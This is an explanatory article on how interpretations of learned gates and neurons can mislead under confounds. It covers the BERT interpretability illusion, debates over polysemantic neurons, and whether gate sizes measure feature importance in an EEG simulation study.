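# When an interpretation of a learned gate fails under controls

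## Gates, and how a correlation can mislead about them

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic, using numbers learned during training. A gate is a learned component whose output multiplies another signal and so sets how much of it passes. Its output for a given input, called the gate value, often lies between 0 (closed, nothing passes) and 1 (open, the whole signal passes). Gates date back at least to 1997, when Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced the long short-term memory network (LSTM), and most language models in use today contain some form of gate.

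An interpretation is a claim about what a component of a trained network computes or what it is for. Researchers usually base interpretations of gates on correlations. They see that gate values rise and fall with something meaningful, such as how hard a word is to predict, and conclude that the gate responds to it. This conclusion is sometimes right, but a confound, a third variable that makes two quantities correlate although neither acts on the other, can produce the same correlation. Researchers can address this with a control, a comparison for which the interpretation and a rival explanation predict different results.

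### The formula and the main kinds

In its simplest form a gate is one factor in a product:

output = g(x) × v(x)

Here x is the input, v(x) is the signal that might pass, and g(x) is the gate value. Both factors depend on x, so a small output can come from a closed gate or from a weak signal behind an open one. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang et al., 2025) gives the general version as Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW). Y is the signal, X is the vector from which the network computes the gate, W is a table of learned weights, σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. A gate may be a single number that scales the whole signal or a list with one number for each entry.

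Memory gates control what a network keeps from earlier in a sequence. An LSTM carries a memory c from step to step and updates it by

c(t) = f(t) × c(t−1) + i(t) × c̃(t)

where c̃(t) is the new candidate content, i(t) is the input gate and f(t) is the forget gate. Despite its name, a forget gate at 1 forgets nothing: as Fan (2026), in *The Homunculus in Deep Learning*, explains, the old memory then passes on intact. Other memory gates do not vary with the input at all. Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025), in *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts*, built a language model that consults stored summaries of earlier sentences, and gave each layer that reads from this store one learned number to scale what comes back. That number changes during training and then stays put for every word of every text.

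A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. A transformer, the standard design, keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router is the gate that selects which subnetworks ("experts") process a token. *Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) uses a router that determines only whether a token goes through a block of layers or skips it. The router computes a weight r for each token. If r is among the k highest in the sequence, the token's vector x becomes x + r × f(x), where f is the block's computation, which also uses the other selected tokens. Otherwise x stays the same. In the paper's best models, only 12.5% of tokens went through each routed block.

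Many transformer layers contain a gated MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Each of its inner units multiplies two numbers computed from the same token's vector. The gate is the number that goes through a nonlinear function before the multiplication. Some common choices for this function have no upper limit and dip slightly below zero, so "open" and "closed" describe these gates only loosely.

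Finally, a gate can apply to the input features, with one number for each sensor or each column of a table. Training can then lower the numbers for features that contribute little, and readers tend to treat the remaining values as a ranking of importance.

### Why a gate invites a story

A trained network contains millions or billions of numbers that people can't interpret by looking at them. A gate value is tempting to interpret because it is one number on a familiar scale, with a name such as "forget", "update" or "memory" that engineers chose before training began. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) describe a similar temptation with single neurons, which people rely on because they can read one signal more easily than they can think in thousands of dimensions. Their example is an LSTM trained to predict words, in which researchers found a unit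 that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. When Donnelly and Roegiest later removed the unit, the network could still detect sentiment about as well as before.

*Investigating gated recurrent neural networks for speech synthesis* (2016) averages the forget gates of 256 units and plots the average over time. The peaks line up with the boundaries between phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. The paper explains that the input features already contained these boundaries, so the match doesn't show that the network discovered phonemes. *Gate Activation Signal Analysis for Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) shows a similar match in another kind of speech network. Sound changes abruptly where one phoneme gives way to the next, so a gate that responded to any abrupt change would produce the same plot.

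A correct description of what an open gate does may not explain how the network learns when to open it. The textbook account is that LSTMs remember over long distances because their gates control what is kept. Fan objects that this doesn't remove the difficulty, because the network has to learn the gate values through the same recurrent computation that had trouble remembering. He tested this on artificial sequences in which the answer depended on two informative tokens among many irrelevant ones. When every training example put the informative tokens far from the end, gated and ungated networks both failed as the sequences grew longer. When he added a small fraction of examples with the informative tokens near the end, the gated networks learned the long task and the ungated ones still failed, so the gates helped only when the training data let the network learn how to set them.

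Qiu and colleagues studied what a gate contributes to attention, the operation by which a token gathers information from other tokens. In a model with 15 billion parameters, a gate on the output of attention lowered perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 6.026 to 5.761. When they replaced the gate with a normalisation step, which rescales each output to a standard size and selects nothing, perplexity still fell to 5.847, about two thirds of the same gain. This suggests that filtering out what the model does not need, the natural explanation for the gain, is not required for most of it. They argue that attention otherwise applies two linear steps in a row, which are equivalent to one, and that almost any nonlinear operation between them lets the network express more. They attribute the rest of the benefit to a kind of filtering, because the most effective gates stay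 close to zero for most of the signal. They also tried a design in which a gate picks among several expert attention heads. Substantial gains remained with a single expert, where there was nothing to choose, so most of the benefit seemed not to depend on the picking.

Researchers now most often interpret routers and similar gates as sending computation to difficult tokens. The evidence is mostly a correlation with entropy, the model's uncertainty about its next prediction. Raposo and colleagues reported, as a preliminary finding, that tokens which pass through more blocks tend to have high-entropy predictions. But later tokens can't attend to a token at a block it skipped, so a router may send an easy token through a block because later predictions need it. Raposo and colleagues therefore concluded that the router must learn something besides difficulty.

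Other papers have been quicker to draw conclusions from a correlation. *DND* (2025), which adds a second pass through a layer for selected tokens, finds that its router often selects high-entropy tokens and treats this as confirmation that the router works as intended. *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers* (2026) says that a plot of one Shakespeare passage confirms a signal sensitive to difficulty. In the plot, the later routers turn down punctuation, spaces and predictable characters more than characters in the middle of content words. But punctuation marks and spaces are not only easy to predict; they are also a distinct class of characters, which a router could recognise without estimating difficulty. The paper leaves to future work the quantitative analysis by token type that could separate these two explanations.

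Token class is a serious candidate because gate values do vary with it. In *What Layers When*, Laitenberger, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) fitted gates to every attention and MLP branch of existing language models and added a penalty that pushes the gate values towards zero. Early layers gave more computation to punctuation and the beginning-of-text marker, while deeper layers gave more to content words.

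### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose a gate's value seems to track surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a token is. *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* (2018) defines surprisal in the usual way, as −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token before it appeared. A token with probability 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and one with probability 1/256 has a surprisal of 8 bits.

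The text contains two equally common classes of token. Class A is connecting words such as "of" and "the", and class B is names and numbers.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean surprisal, first corpus | 2 bits | 8 bits |
| Mean surprisal, second corpus | 6 bits | 4 bits |
| Mean gate value, both corpora | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Standard deviation of surprisal within the class | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits |
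| Standard deviation of gate value within the class | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Correlation of the two within the class | 0 | 0 |

On a scatter plot of the first corpus, the tokens form two clouds, one at the lower left and one at the upper right. Within each cloud, surprisal gives no information about the gate, but a line fitted to all the points rises steeply.

To see how steeply, start from the covariance, the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. For any grouping into classes it splits exactly into two parts:

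Cov(g,s) = E[Cov(g,s|class)] + Cov(E[g|class], E[s|class])

E stands for an average. The first term is the average covariance within the classes, which is 0 here. The second is the covariance between the class means. The overall mean surprisal is 5 bits and the overall mean gate value is 0.5, so class A is 3 bits and 0.2 below these averages, and class B is 3 bits and 0.2 above them. The products of these deviations, (−3) × (−0.2) and 3 × 0.2, are both 0.6, so the covariance is 0.6.

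Variances split in the same way. For surprisal the total is 1.5² + 3² = 11.25, and for the gate 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances:

0.6 / √(11.25 × 0.05) = 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.80

A researcher who computed only this pooled figure would report that surprisal accounts for 64% of the variance in the gate, and more data would only make the figure more precise. (Comparing many gates with many properties also produces correlations by chance, which is a separate problem.) The gate value does predict surprisal on this corpus, but the claim that the gate responds to surprisal fails because the correlation comes entirely from the difference between two classes. A decomposition splits a measured effect into parts that add up to it, to show which part accounts for it.

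Now run the same network on a second corpus, say a set of stock records in which the same names and numbers recur and the connecting words are hard to guess. Mean surprisal is 6 bits for class A and 4 bits for class B. The gate has not changed. Class A now lies 1 bit above the average surprisal and still 0.2 below the average gate value, and class B lies the other way round, so the covariance is −0.2. The variance of surprisal is 1.5² + 1² = 3.25, and the correlation becomes

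−0.2 / √(3.25 × 0.05) ≈ −0.50

If the researcher had started with the stock records, the published interpretation would have been that the gate opens for easy tokens. A cross-dataset test repeats a measurement on data from another source without changing the model. It can reveal misleading interpretations of single neurons as well as gates. For example, one neuron in the language model BERT seemed to represent different things on different datasets.

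The way researchers summarise their data can also make a weak link look strong. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) describes a model that repeats a block of layers for six steps, with a gate on what each step writes. The paper sorts tokens into ten groups by their starting loss (prediction error). The hardest group improves by an average of 5.02 nats and the easiest by 0.49 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A straight line fits the ten group averages almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.998. But improvement is the starting loss minus the final loss, so the starting loss appears on both axes, and a token that starts with little loss has little to gain. A network with no gate might well show a similar line. The correlation between a token's loss and its gate value measures the link directly, and it lies between −0.07 and −0.04 (in this model a lower value means a more open gate). The sign agrees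 with the paper's suggestion that the gate allows slightly more writing for uncertain tokens. But even the strongest correlation accounts for only about half a percent of the variance, and a modest difference between token classes could produce all of it.

### Partial correlation, and controlling for too much

A partial correlation measures how two quantities correlate once a third has been taken into account. One way to compute it is to predict each quantity from the third, subtract the predictions, and correlate what remains. With g for the gate, s for surprisal and c for class, the formula is

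r(g,s given c) = [r(g,s) − r(g,c) × r(s,c)] / √[(1 − r(g,c)²) × (1 − r(s,c)²)]

In the first corpus, class correlates at 0.894 with both the gate and surprisal. The product of these two correlations, 0.80, equals the pooled correlation between the gate and surprisal, so the numerator of the partial correlation is 0. In the second corpus, the product is about −0.50 and the numerator is again 0. The pooled correlation therefore changes sign between the corpora, while the partial correlation is zero in both.

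This control is only as reliable as the class labels. If an automatic tagger randomly mislabels one token in ten, each labelled group in the first corpus is 90% one class and 10% the other, and surprisal and gate value correlate at 0.59 within each group. A researcher would conclude that most of the effect remained after controlling for class, even though there is no effect within either class.

A control can also be a comparison with a simpler rule instead of a correlation. Sivasankar (2026), in *Does Depth Survive Composition, and Can a Router Use It?*, studied networks that predict, one step at a time, how a simulated body will move. The predictor has twelve blocks and can stop early, and a router chooses how many blocks to run at each step. One router, trained to estimate the error of each stopping point, produced up to 12% less error than mixtures of fixed depths with the same average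 computation. But it did no better than fixed schedules, which set the depth by step number alone, whatever the situation. Its advantage over the mixtures therefore doesn't show that it recognises which situations need more work.

Step number plays the part here that token class plays in the constructed example. There was something for a router to find, because an oracle that could see the true next state beat the best schedule by 8 to 28%, but the trained routers did not find it. (Sivasankar added these comparisons after the pre-registered part of the study and calls them exploratory.)

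Controlling for every available variable can hide a real effect. In the constructed example, class affects both surprisal and the gate. Suppose instead that surprisal affects class, and class affects the gate. This is implausible when the classes are connecting words and names, since no context can turn "of" into a name. But it is quite possible if the classes come from the network itself, for instance if a researcher groups tokens by their vectors in a middle layer that has already marked the unexpected ones. Surprisal would then affect the gate through that mark. The correlation within each class and the partial correlation would still be 0, so the researcher would reject a true interpretation.

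The two arrangements can produce identical statistics within one corpus, but a second corpus sometimes helps tell them apart. A reversal like the one above would count against the idea that surprisal sets the class, because an unchanged network that marked unexpected tokens in the first corpus should also mark them in the second. A correlation that merely shrinks from 0.8 to 0.5 fits either arrangement. Properties that are fixed before the network runs, such as a token's part of speech, are safer to control for than properties taken from the network's activity, but even then correlations do not show what would happen if one property changed and the rest stayed the same.

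Testing whether surprisal drives the gate requires an intervention that keeps the token and changes the text before it. For example, "Paris" is expected after "The capital of France is" and very unexpected after "My aunt has a parrot called". The gate's value should change a lot between the two sentences if it follows surprisal, directly or through some internal signal, and hardly at all if it follows the kind of word. The test needs many such pairs, because a new context changes more than surprisal. A complementary test replaces the token with one of the other kind that has the same surprisal.

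Ablation, which means removing or neutralising a component to measure what changes, tests what the gate value does to the output rather than what sets it. One method holds the gate at its average value for every token. A finer version shuffles the gate values among tokens of the same class, which keeps the difference between the classes but breaks any other link between gate values and tokens. If predictions do not get worse, the variation within classes was not contributing to them.

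Raposo and colleagues trained models with random routing, which performed drastically worse than models with learned routing. Laitenberger and colleagues found the same with skipped layers. At 10% less computation, their gated model with one billion parameters averaged 22.6% on tests that require written answers, while the same base model with random skipping averaged 2.2%. So it matters which tokens these gates select. But neither result shows that the gates select tokens by difficulty, because a gate that had learned only which classes of token are useful would also beat random selection.

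Ablation also has limits, and some interventions create the effect they seem to reveal. Leavitt and Morcos point out that a network trained with a component has adapted to its presence, so damage after its removal doesn't prove that a network needs to learn such a component. A lack of damage doesn't prove that the component was idle either, since other units may do the same job. To avoid these problems, they intervened during training, penalising networks for developing neurons that respond selectively to one class of image. They found that the networks largely worked without such neurons and sometimes performed better.

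## A BERT neuron whose meaning changed with the dataset

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) provides the standard example of a cross-dataset test in interpretability research. BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018, turns a sentence into vectors that other programs can use. The vector for a marker at the start of the sentence often serves as a summary of the whole sentence. A "neuron" in this paper is one of the 768 numbers in that vector as it leaves BERT's last layer. These neurons are not gates, but people interpret gates in the same way.

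In this method, a researcher runs the model on a large collection of texts, records the neuron's value (its activation) for each one, and looks for something that the few texts with the highest values have in common. If the top ten are all about football, the researcher calls the neuron a football neuron.

Bolukbasi and colleagues ran the same unmodified BERT model on different datasets and looked at which sentences gave neuron 221 its highest values. On questions from the website Quora, these sentences asked what a song means, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. On Wikipedia, they opened with a date and reported an event, such as a football club's talks about a new stadium. On novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each dataset on its own would have supported a confident label for the neuron, but the three labels have nothing obvious in common.

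### How often patterns appeared and carried over

To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, the researchers used 624,712 sentences from four datasets: the Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. Each set of ten sentences went to two annotators, who judged whether the sentences shared a pattern, which could be a topic, a phrase or a structural feature such as length. A set contained the top ten sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a random direction (a weighted sum of all 768 neurons with random weights), or ten sentences picked at random. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or random ones.

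| | Neurons | Random directions | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both annotators found a pattern | 20 of 25 (80%) | 27 of 33 (82%) | 4 of 29 (14%) |
| Only one found a pattern | 2 (8%) | 6 (18%) | 11 (38%) |
| Neither found a pattern | 3 (12%) | 0 | 14 (48%) |
| Average number of sentences that fit, where there was a pattern | 6.8 | 6.9 | 5.1 |

Annotators found patterns far more often in the top sentences than in random ones, and agreed about them more often, so the patterns were not simply imaginary.

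The patterns changed with the dataset. The paper reports an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets. This average does not show how often a pattern carried over from one dataset to another, because one set of sentences can show several patterns or none. It is also hard to interpret because the table's 25 neuron results are split 5, 8, 6 and 6 among the datasets, so at most five neurons in the table can have results for all four.

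A second measurement in the paper used no annotators and covered every neuron. For each neuron, the researchers sorted a dataset's sentences by activation, split the list into fifths and counted how often a given word appeared in each fifth. They did this for 915 words and punctuation marks that were common enough in all four datasets, and checked whether the count consistently rose or consistently fell from one fifth to the next. Five counts can be ordered in 120 ways, and only two of those are consistent trends, so chance alone would give 1.7%. In single datasets, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs had a consistent trend. Only 1.9% had one in all four datasets, and 1.6% if the trend also had to run in the same direction each time. So only about 5 to 7% of the word trends found in one dataset held in the same direction in all four.

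This test is strict because a word that appears 100 times in a dataset has only about 20 occurrences per fifth, and random variation can easily put two neighbouring fifths in the wrong order. The 1.6% is also much higher than the figure of about 0.06% expected if the trends in the four datasets were unrelated, so some neurons do track something across all kinds of text. But the items with the most widespread trends were quotation marks and words like "can", "is" and "are", not songs or battles.

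### Why there were patterns at all

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to the datasets, to the way BERT arranges sentences, and to the annotators.

The four datasets occupy regions of BERT's vector space distinct enough that a linear classifier could predict with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from. The Quora questions that score highest along a given direction therefore lie in a different region from the highest-scoring sentences from novels, and the two groups need not be alike.

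This explains why the patterns differ, but not why each dataset shows a pattern at all. The researchers attribute that to what they call local semantic coherence, meaning that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. If one question about song lyrics lies at the edge of the Quora region, other questions about song lyrics lie next to it, and a direction that picks out one will pick out several. The annotators then see a theme that comes from the neighbourhood, not the neuron. To check this, the researchers compared how close the top sentences were to one another with how close they were to their nearest neighbours in the full space. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one. The difference is statistically clear when the datasets are pooled, but weaker in each of the two Wikipedia datasets alone. Both scores are small, so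 the comparison supports the explanation without showing that it accounts for every pattern.

Outlier sentences contribute to the illusion. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric, full of nested quotation marks, was among the top ten for 56 different neurons. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places, so someone reading through the neurons one by one would keep seeing the same few sentences. But outliers don't fully explain the illusion, which persisted after the researchers removed the most distant 1% and even 10% of the sentences.

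The annotators also differed a good deal from one another. The strictest found 0.56 patterns per direction and the most generous found 1.6.

### The top of the list and the middle

Ten sentences are 0.006% of the Quora data. The neuron also has a value for every other sentence, and any program that uses BERT's output receives those values.

A real trend can be invisible in the top ten sentences. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a word appears in 2% of the sentences in the lowest fifth of a neuron's range and in 6% of those in the highest fifth. The trend would be clear over a hundred thousand sentences, but if the top ten resemble the rest of their fifth, there is a 54% chance that none of them contains the word. Downward trends are even harder to see. On the Quora data, the word "quick" became steadily rarer as the activation of neuron 275 rose, but a reader wouldn't notice its absence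 from ten sentences. A direction may also combine several concepts. The paper gives the example of a direction that combines ten, where the top ten sentences might include one for each concept and look unrelated.

Neuron 221 illustrates the opposite error, which is to assume that a theme shared by the top-activating sentences is what the neuron tracks across all inputs. This can happen because a single neuron is usually a small part of BERT's vector. The vectors have a typical length of about 14, and single neurons usually lie between −1 and 1, so even a neuron at 1 contributes only about 0.5% of the squared length (1 out of 196). Sentences with the same value for this neuron can differ in the other 767 values, or resemble one another because of them. The same caution applies to gates, for instance when a paper shows a heatmap of gate values for a few selected inputs.

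### What the random directions rule out

Annotators found patterns in random directions as often as in neurons. Nobody trained those directions to represent anything in particular, so a clear theme among a neuron's top sentences is no evidence that training gave that neuron a specific role. The random directions are a null model only for the claim that single neurons are special, because they still come from a trained network and reflect how it groups similar sentences.

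Weighted sums of neurons produce the same illusion as single neurons when people judge them by their top examples from one dataset, so the problem is not only that BERT spreads each concept over several neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues mention work that uses concept directions to measure and reduce bias in language models, and warn that this work could have unintended effects if nobody checks the directions on several datasets. They do not conclude that meaningful directions are absent, and the word trends that held in all four datasets suggest that some exist.

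### Cats and cars, or V shapes

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more things than it has neurons, so unrelated things share neurons. This sharing does little harm if those things rarely occur together. If this explanation is right, a neuron's top examples depend on which of its meanings a dataset contains, and we should expect cases like neuron 221.

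The standard example of a polysemantic neuron comes from InceptionV1, Google's 2014 image-recognition model. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes the original description, which says the neuron responds to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs". The AI company Anthropic (2023) used the same neuron to argue that single neurons are not a natural unit for people to study.

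Nick Cammarata helped write the 2020 paper that made the neuron famous, and now works at Goodfire, which studies the insides of neural networks. In October 2026 he withdrew the old reading in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He writes that he had looked at the pictures of cats and cars hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds wondering what single thing they might show, and saw that it was a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, V-shaped flames and fox faces also excite the neuron, while rounded shapes lower its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that pool tables excite it, but a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not.

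In the essay, Cammarata's working hypothesis is that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, and that design faults and weak tools made the later layers look incoherent. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original model's last layer. His best evidence is that with later design improvements, and the same model size and training data, he finds 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons forced the network to mix concepts, a network of the same size should still mix them. But the comparison depends on what he counts as easy to interpret, which his critics dispute.

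Cammarata also reports a preliminary audit of a language model, Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B. The audit counts poles rather than neurons. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activity. In a gated MLP, the number that the gate multiplies usually determines the sign, so the neuron adds something to the residual stream at one pole and subtracts it at the other. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. Counting by poles favours his thesis somewhat, since a neuron with two unrelated jobs, one at each pole, counts as two successes.

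The 90% measures something different from the earlier 1.7% that news reports compare it with. The 1.7% comes from a 2023 project in which one language model, GPT-4, wrote short explanations for the neurons of an older one, GPT-2 XL. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of some 307,000 neurons. A neuron that someone judges to have one main meaning can still fail that test if its explanation doesn't predict how strongly it responds. The newsletter thezvi makes the same criticism of the comparison. Cammarata has since gone back to GPT-2 XL, and Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. This figure comes from the same model as the 1.7%, but it still measures something different.

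### Whether "one main job" is too loose

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". His main objection, according to IBTimes UK, is that its definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose. Several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

In the essay, Cammarata describes a neuron that detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalisation, in which a neuron grows offshoots the way a branch grows smaller branches. Each step is reasonable, but the first and last meanings have little in common, and enough steps could connect almost any two meanings. Cammarata argues that a neuron with two or three such meanings should count as one neuron with grouped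 meanings, because the network treats them as similar. If he is right, researchers can learn something about the network from the grouping, which they could not do if the meanings were packed together arbitrarily. But they would first have to show that the network treats the meanings as similar, and a list of links that make sense to a person does not show this.

Nanda has another worry that a tighter definition would not resolve. According to Hindustan Times, he thinks researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could play a quite different role when it fires together with another neuron.

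Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the new version clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. This is a weaker claim than saying the neuron detects only V shapes.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, followed with the technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November. They group the small circuits involving a neuron into clusters, which they call modes. A neuron can have one mode, mostly one, or several, and the paper describes a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for "tornado". This partly answers Nanda's objection because it replaces a judgement about relatedness with a count, although the count still depends on how finely the clustering divides the circuits. They conclude that neurons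 are "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable".

The BERT result and the result from Tigges and colleagues can both be true because they concern different kinds of neurons. Tigges and colleagues study the hidden units inside MLP layers. Each of these units passes through its own nonlinear function, which makes individual units more likely to learn specific roles during training. The BERT neurons are entries in a layer's output vector, where no comparable operation singles out individual entries, so it is unsurprising that random directions did as well as single neurons there.

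Another reply is to judge neurons by their outputs instead of their inputs. The newsletter Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Cammarata as saying that a neuron's job is often "to gate a region of the network", so what matters is what it lets through. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, cite the BERT illusion as one reason the field gave up on neurons, and then look at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on two questions that look unrelated, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This test would miss a neuron that added one concept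 in some texts and an unrelated one in others, which is the kind of change the BERT study found.

### Telling a real theme from one found afterwards

A theme that someone finds by looking at the examples will fit them, even if only by chance. Suppose a reader has 1,000 possible themes in mind and each applies to 5% of all sentences (again, invented numbers). A theme chosen in advance has about a 1.2% chance of fitting at least three of ten random sentences, so a reader who looks at the sentences before choosing can expect 11 or 12 of the 1,000 themes to fit that well.

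Neuron 221 could be examined in the same way as the cat and car neuron. The paper prints nine of its top sentences, three from each of three datasets, and all nine contain a proper name, such as Eric Clapton, Everton or Lara. The neuron may have responded to names in every dataset, or names may be so common in these datasets that many sets of nine sentences would share them. The nine sentences can't test the name idea because it came from them. A fair test would count names in each fifth of the neuron's range in all four datasets, and check whether its value drops when the names are replaced with "he" or "the company".

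The two interpretations of the cat and car neuron predict different responses to two groups of pictures. If the neuron responds to V shapes, it should respond to a V in objects that are neither cats nor cars, and respond less to cats and cars without one, such as a car seen from the side. If it responds to cats and cars, it should not respond to a V in other objects, and should respond no less to cats and cars without one. The flames and pool tables belong to the first group and favour the V interpretation. They are stronger evidence if Cammarata predicted them than if he came across them while looking through the neuron's responses. The cat legs in the original description also need an explanation.

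Tigges and colleagues include tests of this kind. In detection, as researchers generally use the term, someone uses only the description to pick out the texts that activate the neuron. In simulation, they use it to predict the neuron's activation values. In input synthesis, they write new texts from the description and check whether the neuron responds. For the BERT problem, the texts should come from several sources and cover the whole range of activations, because a description that fits only the top examples would pass a test limited to those examples. If recursive generalisation is correct, the neuron should also respond to "iy" earlier in training than to "diy", and to "diy" earlier than to "do it yourself". Researchers could check this on copies of the model saved at different points in training.

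These tests should also include random directions, which Tigges and colleagues use as a baseline. The comparison is most informative when the people or programs that write the descriptions do not know which items are neurons, and spend equal effort on neurons and random directions. In the BERT study, the figures were 80% for neurons and 82% for random directions. The 90% for Qwen3-32B should be compared with a figure for random directions, obtained with the same definition of "one main job".

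## Reading the size of a gate as importance: an EEG experiment

Ranking input features by the size of their gates requires no further training, while the usual way to measure importance is to retrain the network once for every feature. But a network can predict well even if its gate values are a poor guide to which features it needs.

### Why training does not fix the size of a gate

A gate g multiplies a feature x, and the next layer multiplies the result by a weight w. The contribution is w × g × x, so w and g affect the output only through their product. A gate of 0.8 with a weight of 0.5 gives a product of 0.4, and so does a gate of 0.2 with a weight of 2.

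Hu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *SWIM*, point out a version of this problem in their own system, whose gates weight measurements of a simulated robot arm and the objects it handles. Multiplying every gate by a number b below 1 and dividing the next layer's weights by b leaves every prediction unchanged. Their training also penalises the sum of the gate values, which favours this rescaling because it lowers the penalty. They conclude that training does not determine the absolute size of their gates, and they use only the relative sizes.

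The same exchange works for one gate at a time, so predictions do not determine the gates' ranking either. A softmax forces the gates to sum to 1, so they cannot all shrink together, but their ranking can still change. For example, two gates of 0.5 with weights of 1 give the same output as gates of 0.2 and 0.8 with weights of 2.5 and 0.625.

Some designs remove part of this freedom. In *Learning Efficient Convolutional Networks through Network Slimming*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2017) used a learned scaling factor to decide which channels of an image network to delete. They explain that the factor's size means nothing by itself, because the layer before it can amplify whatever the factor reduces. They therefore placed the factor directly after a normalisation step, since normalising afterwards would cancel it. This stops the layer before the factor from compensating, but the layer after it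 still can.

Penalising both the gates and the weights they multiply is more effective. In the example above, the squares of gate and weight sum to 0.89 for the first pair and 4.04 for the second. The smallest possible sum for a product of 0.4 is 0.8, when both numbers are about 0.63, so a penalty on the squares leads to one solution. *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating* (Kolb, Frost and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result for gates that do not vary with the input. Once training with this penalty has settled, the size of each gate is determined by the size of its product with its weights, so ranking the gates also ranks the features by their effective weights. Without the penalty, in idealised training with very small steps, the difference between the squared gate and the squared size of its weights never changes, so the final gate values depend partly on their starting values.

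### Features that can replace each other

Even a ranking by effective weight can mislead when two features carry the same information. Suppose the second feature is an exact copy of the first and their effective weights must add up to 1. Weights of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5 and 0.5 give the same predictions, so training can open either gate or both.

A penalty may determine which of these solutions training reaches, but the result then reflects the penalty and not the data. With one gate per feature, the penalty that Kolb and colleagues use is the same however training divides the weight between two exact copies. With two or more gates multiplied together for each feature, the penalty is smallest when all the weight is on one copy. The starting values can also affect which solution training reaches. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) studies a simplified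 network that starts with duplicate neurons. Changing only the relative sizes of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights can determine whether the neurons share a feature or one of them learns it alone, even when the change affects neither the initial nor the final predictions.

The robot measurements, for example, include both the sine and the cosine of each joint angle. As Hu and colleagues strengthened the penalty, the gate for the sine of the first joint's angle was among the first to shrink, while the gate for its cosine remained among the five largest. Someone who saw only the small gate might conclude that the first joint was unimportant.

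These gates were still informative. When Hu and colleagues added 26 irrelevant variables to the 22 real ones, none of the added variables received a gate above 0.31, and the ranking of the real ones barely changed. Weighting the measurements by their gates also raised the robot's success rate by about one percentage point over equal weights. So gate values can track relevance, but this isn't guaranteed and has to be tested in each network.

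### The EEG experiment

Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG*. Simulation-based inference estimates a simulator's parameters from data when there is no usable formula for the probability of the data given the parameters. Researchers run the simulator many times with known parameters and train a network on the results to estimate which parameter values are plausible for new data.

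The simulator was the Jansen–Rit model, which describes interacting groups of neurons in a small column of the cortex and produces rhythms like those in EEG (electrical activity recorded at the scalp). The network had to recover four parameters: the strength of the connections, the average input, how quickly the synapses respond, and the strength of inhibition. Deshmukh and colleagues placed the simulated source in the visual cortex, computed the signal at the five electrodes most sensitive to it, and added noise.

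They summarised three seconds of signal at each electrode with seven features. Total signal power measures how large the signal is. Skewness and kurtosis describe the distribution of its values, and dominant frequency and spectral slope describe its frequencies. The other two are Hjorth mobility, which is related to the average frequency, and Hjorth complexity, which reflects how much the signal differs from a pure sine wave.

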